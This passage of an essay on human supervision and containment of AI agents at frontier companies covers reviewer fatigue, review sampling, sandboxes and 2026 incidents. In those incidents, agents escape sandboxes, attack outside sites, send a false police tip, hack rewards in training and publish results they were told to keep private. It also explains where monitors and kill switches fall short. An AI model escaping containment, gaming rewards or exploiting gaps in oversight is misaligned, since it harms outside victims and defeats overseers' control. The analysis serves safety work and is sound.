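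- Staff catch far fewer mock attacks when the AI is switched off.
- They almost never find an attack that the AI hasn't flagged, and rarely overrule it.
- They spend less and less time on each alert.
- Work stops when the AI is unavailable, or nobody on the shift remembers how to do it by hand.
- A staffing plan or safety case gives the AI as the reason for dropping another safeguard or allowing riskier work.

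Some of these signs are ambiguous. Staff may rarely overrule the AI because it is usually right, or because they have stopped checking (the next section describes experiments on this). An exercise with the AI switched off is more informative. In 40 mock attacks, staff who miss 5% would miss about two and staff who miss 30% would miss about 12. Even this exercise probably overstates how well they would do in a real attack, because defenders know when a test is taking place, as Bunn notes about nuclear sites.

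### The alignment uncanny valley

*Machines of Faithful Obedience* argues that partly successful alignment could be more dangerous than total failure, which is the essayist's main worry about the future. Nobody would give sensitive work to an obviously unreliable model. But a model could become reliable enough to build a good record, and companies could trust it before anyone can bring its failure rate close to zero. They would then discover the remaining failures in real use, when it may be too late. The essay calls this the alignment "uncanny valley", after the idea that almost-human robots disturb people more than crude ones do.

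The danger can grow even while the model improves, if the company's unsupervised use of it grows faster than its reliability. Suppose a model fails in one of every 1,000 tasks, and the company lets it do 1,000 tasks a year without supervision, so the company should expect one failure a year. A later model fails in only one of every 100,000 tasks, so the company lets it do a million a year and should now expect ten failures.

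Supervision would lapse because employees would rarely see the newer model fail. An employee who checks 50 tasks a day, 250 days a year, would find a failure by the older model about once a month, but one by the newer model only about every eight years. The newer model's failures may also be more serious, since the company trusts it with more sensitive work.

Growth on this scale is plausible, given how quickly Anthropic's internal use of Claude has grown. But much of that work is supervised and most errors in it are probably harmless, so the argument matters mainly for tasks where a single failure could do severe harm.

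The essay recommends reaching "multiple 9's of reliability," meaning 99.9% or better, before using AI in applications that need such reliability. Its model is cryptography, where a longer key reduces an attacker's chance of success exponentially, so engineers can make that chance as small as they like with modest extra computation. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows whether spending more on alignment improves reliability at a similar rate.

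Showing that a model is reliable enough is difficult too, since confirming a failure rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 realistic tests without a failure. A company might combine several less reliable safeguards instead, but then it would have to show that they fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a paper on conventional software by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't establish this independence at very low failure rates.

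### Comparing AI with the realistic alternative

Several readers of *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* would object that people fail too. One called the choice "a numbers game" and said to use AI if it makes fewer mistakes than people and, if it makes more, to decide whether its other advantages outweigh the extra mistakes. Another proposed that companies make a safety case showing that using AI is no riskier than "the reasonable alternative".

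The right comparison is with what the company would do without the AI, and it sometimes favours AI even as a replacement. An AI detector that misses 10% of attacks is worse than a full team that misses 5%. But if the company can't find staff for the night shift, there may otherwise be nobody watching, and the AI would be a large improvement. The company would still be relying on it fully, so the use would be safety-critical and would need other safeguards.

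The comparison can also be misleading if it assumes that people would do as much work as the AI. Suppose engineers fail in one of every 10,000 tasks. If they did all of the million tasks in the earlier example, the company should expect 100 failures, ten times as many as with the AI. But if the company could hire only enough engineers for 50,000 tasks, it should expect five. The AI would then cause twice as many failures despite being more reliable per task, and the company would have to decide whether completing the other 950,000 tasks is worth five more expected failures.

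Average failure rates also don't show how failures cluster. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made some of the same mistakes, but when a company runs thousands of copies of one model, every copy has the same faults. An average of ten failures a year could mean ten separate incidents every year, or nine years without failures and then 100 at once from a single cause, which might be more than the company's staff could handle.

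## What human supervision can and cannot catch

In the 2025 exchange, the essayist was comfortable with AI doing research as long as human employees supervised it. How much protection this gives depends on how they supervise. An employee who approves each command before it runs can prevent harm, while one who reads the logs a week later can only discover it. How much either catches also depends on how much work they have to check and whether they can judge it.

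### Three forms of supervision

Human-in-the-loop supervision requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. It best suits irreversible actions, such as giving someone access to model weights, but it is slow because the agent has to wait. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, quotes an Anthropic estimate that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that wants to go faster will be tempted to ask for approval less often.

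A person can also watch an agent and interrupt it if something goes wrong. This works only if the person can notice the harm, decide what to do and act faster than the harm develops. In OpenAI's September incident, someone promptly began reviewing the alert, but the run continued for hours.

Review after the work is finished can catch a flaw in code or training data before other systems depend on it, and it can reveal patterns that no single action would show, but it can't bring back stolen weights. The reviewer can be more independent, though. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who report directly to the board and could check whether the other two forms of supervision work.

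Whatever the form, the supervisor needs five things, and a company can lose any of them gradually.

| What the supervisor needs | How a company can lose it |
|---|---|
| Time to look before the harm happens | Agents produce more changes than the staff can read |
| Enough understanding to judge the work | Staff stop reading and writing code themselves |
| Information that doesn't come from the agent | The reviewer sees only the agent's own summary |
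| Authority to refuse or stop the work | Staff can raise a concern, but only a senior manager can halt a run |
| No penalty for refusing | Managers blame the reviewer for a late release |

If one of these is missing, the reviewer can still click "approve", and the company's records will look the same as before. Even people who get a timely alert can misjudge it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did before the Hugging Face attack.

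### What research on automation has found

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers of industrial plants automated the parts they knew how to automate and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. But operators lose skills they no longer practise, and even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for much longer than half an hour.

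Similar problems have since turned up in programming. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, which are the skills a code reviewer needs, and on average it didn't save them much time.

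Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviews earlier experiments on complacency, where people monitor a machine too little, and automation bias, where people accept its output without checking it enough. Both affected experts as well as beginners. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias. Accountability may work better. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less bias.

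The automation in those studies was much simpler than a language model, and it couldn't argue for its own recommendations. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered more recent AI, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, which is what a reviewer does. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better.

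The experiments measured average performance, but supervision exists mainly to catch rare, severe errors, so the results don't establish that companies should remove human reviewers as models improve. A reviewer who wrongly rejects some good changes lowers the average but may still be worth having if they stop one disastrous change. The finding is a better argument against asking people to recheck everything than against having them check the most dangerous actions.

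People may also defer to an AI that is working against them. Pistillo and colleagues describe a recent trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with the agents chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them might have chosen it anyway, but the rate is high enough that a person's signature on an agent's proposal is weak evidence that the person made the decision.

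Laws often require human oversight without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight they require. The policies can also do harm, by making a faulty system seem acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they use an algorithm. The same requirement could reasonably apply to AI companies.

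### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of requests according to an earlier figure in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts safe commands from dangerous ones) decides instead of the user.

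The approval rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch dangerous requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all requests. Anthropic ran a more informative test, using commands known to be dangerous. According to the software blog Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The human rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

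These results suggest that having a person approve every command is almost useless as a safeguard, at least in the way Claude Code asked for approval. Adding human reviewers after the classifier wouldn't help much either. If they caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, they would stop about 16 and let 100 through. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it says customers on its business plans who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The test also covered single commands, whereas people decide more slowly and carefully whether to approve a training run or release a model.

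Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections are probably about taste or misunderstood instructions, but people still seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them rarely and about something substantial. A company could have people approve the plan for a sensitive task, then use technical limits to keep the agent to that plan.

### What happened to review when output doubled

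In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, usually reviewed before being added to the codebase.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached its goal after ten months.

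| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests without human review rose roughly ninefold.

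Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to bug fixes soon afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though these measures miss security incidents and slow decline. The result is fairly reassuring for ordinary software, but it is weaker evidence about flaws in training data or safety tests, because developers only reverse a change when someone notices that it is bad.

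The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases, so it isn't typical. But Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than they had on changes in early 2024, and 54% fewer on other changes. About 80% of non-AI changes still got a human review, so a company that tracks only whether changes were reviewed could miss the decline. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understand less, however, since some of the code may need less discussion.

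### How much a fixed number of reviewers can check

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes a day and a person needs ten minutes to review one. Reviewing them all would take about 1,667 hours, or 208 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. If the company can't hire that many, it has to leave some changes unread or have people read faster.

It could review a random 5% instead, which takes about ten people. Any particular bad change then has only a 5% chance of being in the sample. But if the same fault occurs in 60 changes, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

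1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. Sampling therefore suits repeated faults, such as an agent's habit of weakening tests. It's a poor defence against a single irreversible act.

The calculation holds only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise half, the chance of catching at least one of the 60 falls to about 78%, and it takes nearly 120 faulty changes to get back to 95%. Staff may also find the fault late. If it occurs once a day and reviewers always recognise it, they will find it after 20 days on average, and then they have to track down the earlier cases.

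The company would do better to add a full review of the riskiest changes. If 1% of the 10,000 changes affect training data, safety tests or monitoring, about 13 people could divide those 100 changes among themselves and spend an hour on each. The company should select these changes using a fixed rule, such as which files they modify. If the agent selected them, its mistakes could keep a dangerous change from reviewers.

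Real safety reviews cover far less than 5%. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) each week, and people read about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They estimate that this is at most 0.0001% of all transcripts on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software filters and summarises the flags first, so the 50 should contain more real problems than a random sample would. The estimate also leaves out the agent work that engineers see while doing their ordinary jobs. But if the filters wrongly remove a certain kind of problem, people won't find it by reading the transcripts that remain. Staff would also have to sample transcripts that the monitors didn't flag.

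### How supervision can fail with every part working

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole system around a coding agent inside an AI company. It models a generic company from public documents and applies three methods developed for older safety-critical systems.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether an early design gives every safety task to someone with the information and authority to do it. Applying it to the companies' published safety frameworks produced about 50 findings. For example, the frameworks name someone who can let staff use a model before an audit is complete, but nobody who can cut back its use. They also don't identify who can pause a model or keep access rules up to date. The companies may well have given people these jobs without saying so, but outsiders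 can't tell whether anyone has the authority to refuse, one of the five things a supervisor needs.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats the company as a hierarchy in which each level gives commands to the one below and gets information back. Analysts ask how a command could be unsafe, for example by coming too late. In one scenario, security staff correctly decide to shut down an agent, but it does the damage before the company's approval procedure is finished. In another, the warning sits in a queue. Nobody has made a mistake in either case, and testing the model wouldn't reveal the problem.

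The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ordinary variations in work that combine to cause harm. It led the team to four patterns:

- Several safeguards loosen together because they face the same pressure to save time. Exceptions to the access rules pile up, staff remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and review stays the same while the volume of code grows.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one.
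- The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work, including any errors that it makes consistently.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code for themselves. This can happen to careful reviewers with plenty of time.

Reviewers could reduce the last problem by looking at the code and independent test results before they open the explanation.

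A company's "monitoring" may be weaker supervision than the word suggests, because it can mean reviewing work afterwards rather than watching it and being able to step in. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* notes that OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrived about 30 minutes after a session ended, when the code could already be in use.

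The team worked from public descriptions of how companies are supposed to operate, so it couldn't confirm that any of these patterns occur. It also didn't rank them by likelihood or severity. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, which wouldn't hold for an agent deliberately working against its supervisors. Companies can best use the results as a list of things to check. The first pattern is at least plausible, because He and colleagues saw human review become thinner as the volume of code grew.

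### What AI reviewers add

AI reviewers are an obvious way to make up for the shortage of human ones, since they can read every change, respond in seconds and work around the clock. In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, so requiring human approval for each command would have made users less safe. An AI reviewer can also show a person which ten lines matter in a thousand-line change.

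A company still needs people. As the previous section showed, models tend to make the same mistakes, so an AI reviewer may miss the faults that an AI author introduces. A person who reads only the AI reviewer's summary will miss them too. The company can measure an AI reviewer's accuracy only on cases where someone already knows the right answer. For a new training method or an unfamiliar kind of agent behaviour, someone has to work that out first.

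Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding unless someone can prove that the review is adequate, and that approval without understanding is meaningless. This standard may be too strict for routine commands, where a tested classifier clearly does better than a distracted user. It is much more convincing for changes to training, safety tests or monitoring, where nobody has comparable evidence for AI review and an error could affect every later model.

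It is already becoming harder for researchers to understand the work they supervise. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam also said that researchers increasingly depend on models even to perceive what is going on. Someone in that position can't tell whether an AI reviewer is right, and so can't really overrule it.

A sensible division of work is for AI reviewers to check everything and block clear dangers, while people examine the most sensitive changes, a random sample of what the AI passed, and cases where two reviewers disagree. People also need to examine the original code or data often enough to stay good at judging it.

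### Measuring whether review keeps pace

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check and leaving fewer people who understand it, but it can also narrow the gap by freeing researchers' time or providing better tools for checking. The paper proposes 14 measures, including the hours researchers spend on oversight, the share of AI-produced work found to have defects at each level of review, and a list of what agents may do without human approval.

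Defect rates are useful, but they come late and leave out defects that nobody has found. A company can get an earlier measure by planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. AI companies have begun to test their monitors this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Like mock attacks, such a test would probably give overly optimistic results, and the company would have to make sure that no planted flaw ended up in a real model.

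Speed matters as much as accuracy. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding up the time from an agent's action to the alert, from the alert to a human review, and from the review to a fix. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and staff kept to their usual 50 reviews a week, reviewing them all would take almost two years. Staff could work faster in an emergency, but a company should find out how much faster before an incident happens.

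Carlucci and colleagues would also track the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the access rules. They recommend publishing only summaries and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help an attacker.

None of these measures directly tests whether anyone understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts pick a piece of research and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it, who can't use AI to answer. Each important part of the design, the code and the process behind the research needs at least one person in the group who understands it, but they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which nobody fully can. If they fail, the company has to hold back any release that depends on the work until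 they can show they understand it. The audits shouldn't affect anyone's performance review, because staff who fear punishment have a reason to hide what they don't know.

The audits rely on sampling too. If staff fail to understand a quarter of the projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If they fail to understand only 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Nobody has yet tried the audits at a frontier company, and good auditors would be hard to find because they need to be as expert as the researchers they question.

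## What containment prevents and where it has failed

Containment means technical limits on what a model can reach. When the essayist accepted AI research in 2025, the model was to work inside containers as well as under human supervision. Even if supervisors get tired or fall behind, a model can't send data over a connection that doesn't exist.

### What containment restricts

| What the company limits | A typical limit | What it can prevent | What remains possible |
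|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Block all outgoing connections except a short approved list | Attacks on outside systems, or sending model weights out | Damage inside the company |
| Files and credentials | Provide only the files and keys the task needs | Changes to other teams' code, or use of staff accounts | Misuse of the files the task does need |
| Computing power | Cap the number of chips and the running time | Large training runs that nobody ordered | Small but harmful jobs |
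| Contact with other agents | Give each agent separate storage and no shared services | Agents pooling discoveries or dividing up an attack | Each agent's own errors |

A gap in one limit can undo another. For example, an agent without internet access may be able to pass a message to one that has it.

Companies therefore use layered isolation, placing several barriers around the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers around the company's research models. A sandbox (a sealed computing environment) restricts what the model's commands can do. A virtual machine (software that imitates a whole computer) separates the work from the real machine. Network barriers cut the whole cluster of machines off from the internet.

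Even a small chance of escape matters when a company repeats a test many times. If one run in 10,000 found a way out, the chance of at least one escape in 50,000 runs would be

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. (The numbers are illustrative.) If the agents can also contact one another, one escape may be enough for all of them.

Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access its current task requires. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access (access that is always available, even when no one needs it) to model weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now also block all outgoing traffic by default.

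OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* already described least privilege and a short list of approved outside connections in 2024. But a capable agent may be able to misuse any connection on that list.

Engineers have to decide what a system does when its safeguards break. A system that fails closed stops the work, much as a train's air brakes come on when the pressure drops. A system that fails open lets the work continue unchecked.

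### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. Agents that were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another got both. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

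OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found flaws in it that nobody knew about. OpenAI's monitors and several protections that customers' models have could have limited the damage, but OpenAI hadn't extended them to this test. In later trials of the same test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the first security response in July didn't grasp its significance.

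A company has good reason to remove some safeguards in such a test, because it wants to know what the model could do without them. But that makes containment more important, and the tasks themselves can make it harder to maintain. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Agents that can't finish a task may keep looking for another way, so Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm beforehand that each task is solvable.

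OpenAI's agents had other outside victims besides Hugging Face. They reportedly hacked an Australian government website and took over a German-language site, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reported. A company that checks only its own systems can underestimate the harm from a containment failure.

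Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. A misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in evaluations dating back to April. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. After a wider search, Anthropic had found four cases by September, all in evaluations by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

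Anthropic reported that the evaluations ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. That barrier held, but it protected Anthropic and not the outsiders. The company has since acknowledged that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

The models' instructions also falsely described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. It now recommends telling a model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it can't. That instruction still applies if the barrier fails, though the model may disobey it.

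On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The breach did little damage, as far as is known. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reported that the run did not stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers and won't resume training that model.

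On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its models had submitted forms on live websites, run commands on a university's server and got around restrictions on paid data (the Tribune, *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*). Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and the cases much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

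In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police system flagged the tip as spam on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions hadn't prohibited submitting forms. A stronger sandbox might have prevented OpenAI's breaches, but it wouldn't have prevented this tip, because Anthropic had deliberately given the model web access. Anthropic would have needed to limit what the model could do online.

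### What leaves a container through normal use

Even a perfect container wouldn't be enough to show that a supervised model inside it is safe, because research is useful only if its results leave the container. An agent can write a flawed training program without using the internet, and if an engineer then copies the program into the company's codebase, the flaw gets out even though the container worked as intended.

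The same applies to data and findings. One danger described in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* is that a model could bury inconvenient results. This requires no unusual network traffic or stolen credentials, because the people who use the model's results carry them across the containment boundary themselves.

A contained training run can also teach a model unwanted behavior. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started finding ways to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. Two months later, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments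 in use longer.

To test the effects of exploitable training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic had deliberately concentrated the bad environments, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. But it does show that a model can develop a fault while training inside a container and still have it in its weights when it is used outside.

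The essayist's claim is therefore right about experiments whose results people can check thoroughly or throw away, but too optimistic about work that goes into later models or their safety tests. For that work, the company needs to inspect what comes out of the container as carefully as it limits what the agent can reach, and someone should reproduce important findings from the original data.

### Training without live internet access

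OpenAI announced on 23 October that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so the company can't count on them to behave well online.

The models instead use what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved web pages. They still have browsers, code environments and other tools, but can contact only authorised agents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company wants the boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", as quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). That is a suitable standard after July, because a boundary designed only to prevent accidents wouldn't stop an agent that searches for flaws.

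In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, OpenAI says the model found a way out of "this offline world". The company had therefore already removed live access by the time of the September breach, but it failed to enforce the removal. Some coverage instead presented offline training as a response to the breach.

The "offline" environment still had a few connections, which OpenAI kept for running and monitoring its experiments. When OpenAI's agents attacked the strengthened environment, they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or one that a monitor would notice too late. The agents did find ways to escape virtual machines and to communicate between separate tasks.

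Anthropic had started to restrict internet access two weeks earlier, and in its October report it extended the restriction to all internal evaluations. The company will keep the restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. According to The Tribune, Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every case in the report, but this was an easy test because the company introduced the tools in response to those cases. OpenAI will also restore wider access once its safeguards justify it, but according to Engadget, OpenAI hasn't described the improvements this would require.

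### Stopping work within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a model from producing output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an ID number, and agentic jobs must also have an approved safety case. Each time a job requests model output, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, the software rejects further requests from that job.

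The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which exists because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking every request from scratch. In 35 seconds, a 10-gigabit connection could carry about 44 gigabytes, only a small part of a frontier model's weights. In the two and a half hours that the September run continued, the same connection could carry more than 11 terabytes, which could include all of the weights.

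OpenAI placed the stop in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change their own programs and could accidentally remove a safeguard there during an ordinary edit. Control Room also fails closed, meaning the models refuse all requests whenever it is unavailable. This already applied to frontier research in November and was due to cover the rest within days, according to the Russian-language news outlet The Insider. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, which would otherwise bypass it.

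The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A response could therefore meet both targets and still take an hour before the 35 seconds started. The monitor for frontier training can now send a stop order itself, which could save most of that time.

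Detection also seems to have improved. When OpenAI ran its new monitors on records of the July attack, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI had already studied that attack closely, so the monitors may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

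Control Room can stop a model, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own program may keep running afterward. If an agent has already started a file transfer or a training run, the company needs a separate way to end it. OpenAI also hasn't published independent test results, or said how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

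Outside checks may fill part of this gap. Later in November, OpenAI named four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What isolation costs

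Disconnecting the models from the internet is difficult because training uses many outside tools, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer described these difficulties in September but considered the problem solvable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

The safeguards also take computing power and staff from other work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also reports great cost and delays to its frontier research. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during a companywide effort that began in April. In that effort, it overlooked evaluations, especially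 those run by outside partners, which is where the July incidents occurred.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that physically separating datacenters from the internet would mean stationing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

Adler's objection is strong against complete physical separation but weaker against OpenAI's approach, which keeps a few connections. This avoids much of the inconvenience but leaves more places to defend. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, so offline training is at least possible at a leading company.

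Containment can also make safety problems harder to find. OpenAI wants its models to browse websites and use apps for customers, but saved pages can't reproduce everything that happens on live ones. For example, a model trained on a copy of a police website never has to deal with an officer who reads a false tip. Some failures may therefore appear only when staff or customers start using the model.

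Acting alone is still a burden for a company because much of the benefit goes to outsiders. Better containment at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI pays for it, and rivals that skip it can move faster. Anthropic's restrictions make this less of a concern for now. Legal liability could also help by making companies pay for the harm they do to others. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that about 80 incidents showed a loss of control.

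### When staff start to use the model

Containment is easiest in training, where the company can supply saved web pages and practice tasks. To help an employee with a fault in a live system, the model needs to read discussions in Slack (a workplace messaging service), change the company's code and run commands on its infrastructure. Each of these requires an exception to containment. Blocking them all would be safer but would leave the model of little use for this work.

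OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September covered only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use its models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI said it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, but alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important once a model has wider access. It also concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

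This change is necessary, but it makes safety depend more on the model's behaviour. A blocked connection works whatever the model tries to do, but alignment protects the company only if the model keeps behaving well in situations its tests didn't cover.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. In one case, according to Transformer, the model published test results despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI suspended access, then restored it with a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can detect a harmful plan even when each step looks harmless.

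The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to look more closely. OpenAI tested it on a small set of past cases and found that it caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and that those it missed were low-severity. The result is encouraging, but the test, like the replay of the July attack, covered only problems OpenAI already knew about.

Anthropic uses sandboxes or classifiers for its most autonomous internal agents and automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. These measures are good replacements for a complete barrier because they still limit particular actions.

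Once a model has access to Slack, code and infrastructure, its permissions should therefore cover only the current task and expire when that task ends. It may need permission to read a discussion but not to post, or to propose a code change but not to approve it. A compromised Slack message shouldn't give the agent new authority, since agents in the July attack accepted instructions from one another. When a monitor pauses a session that involves model weights, training data or the monitors themselves, someone other than the user should decide whether it resumes, because the user wants to finish the task.

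## Ways to draw the line: thresholds, evidence and pauses

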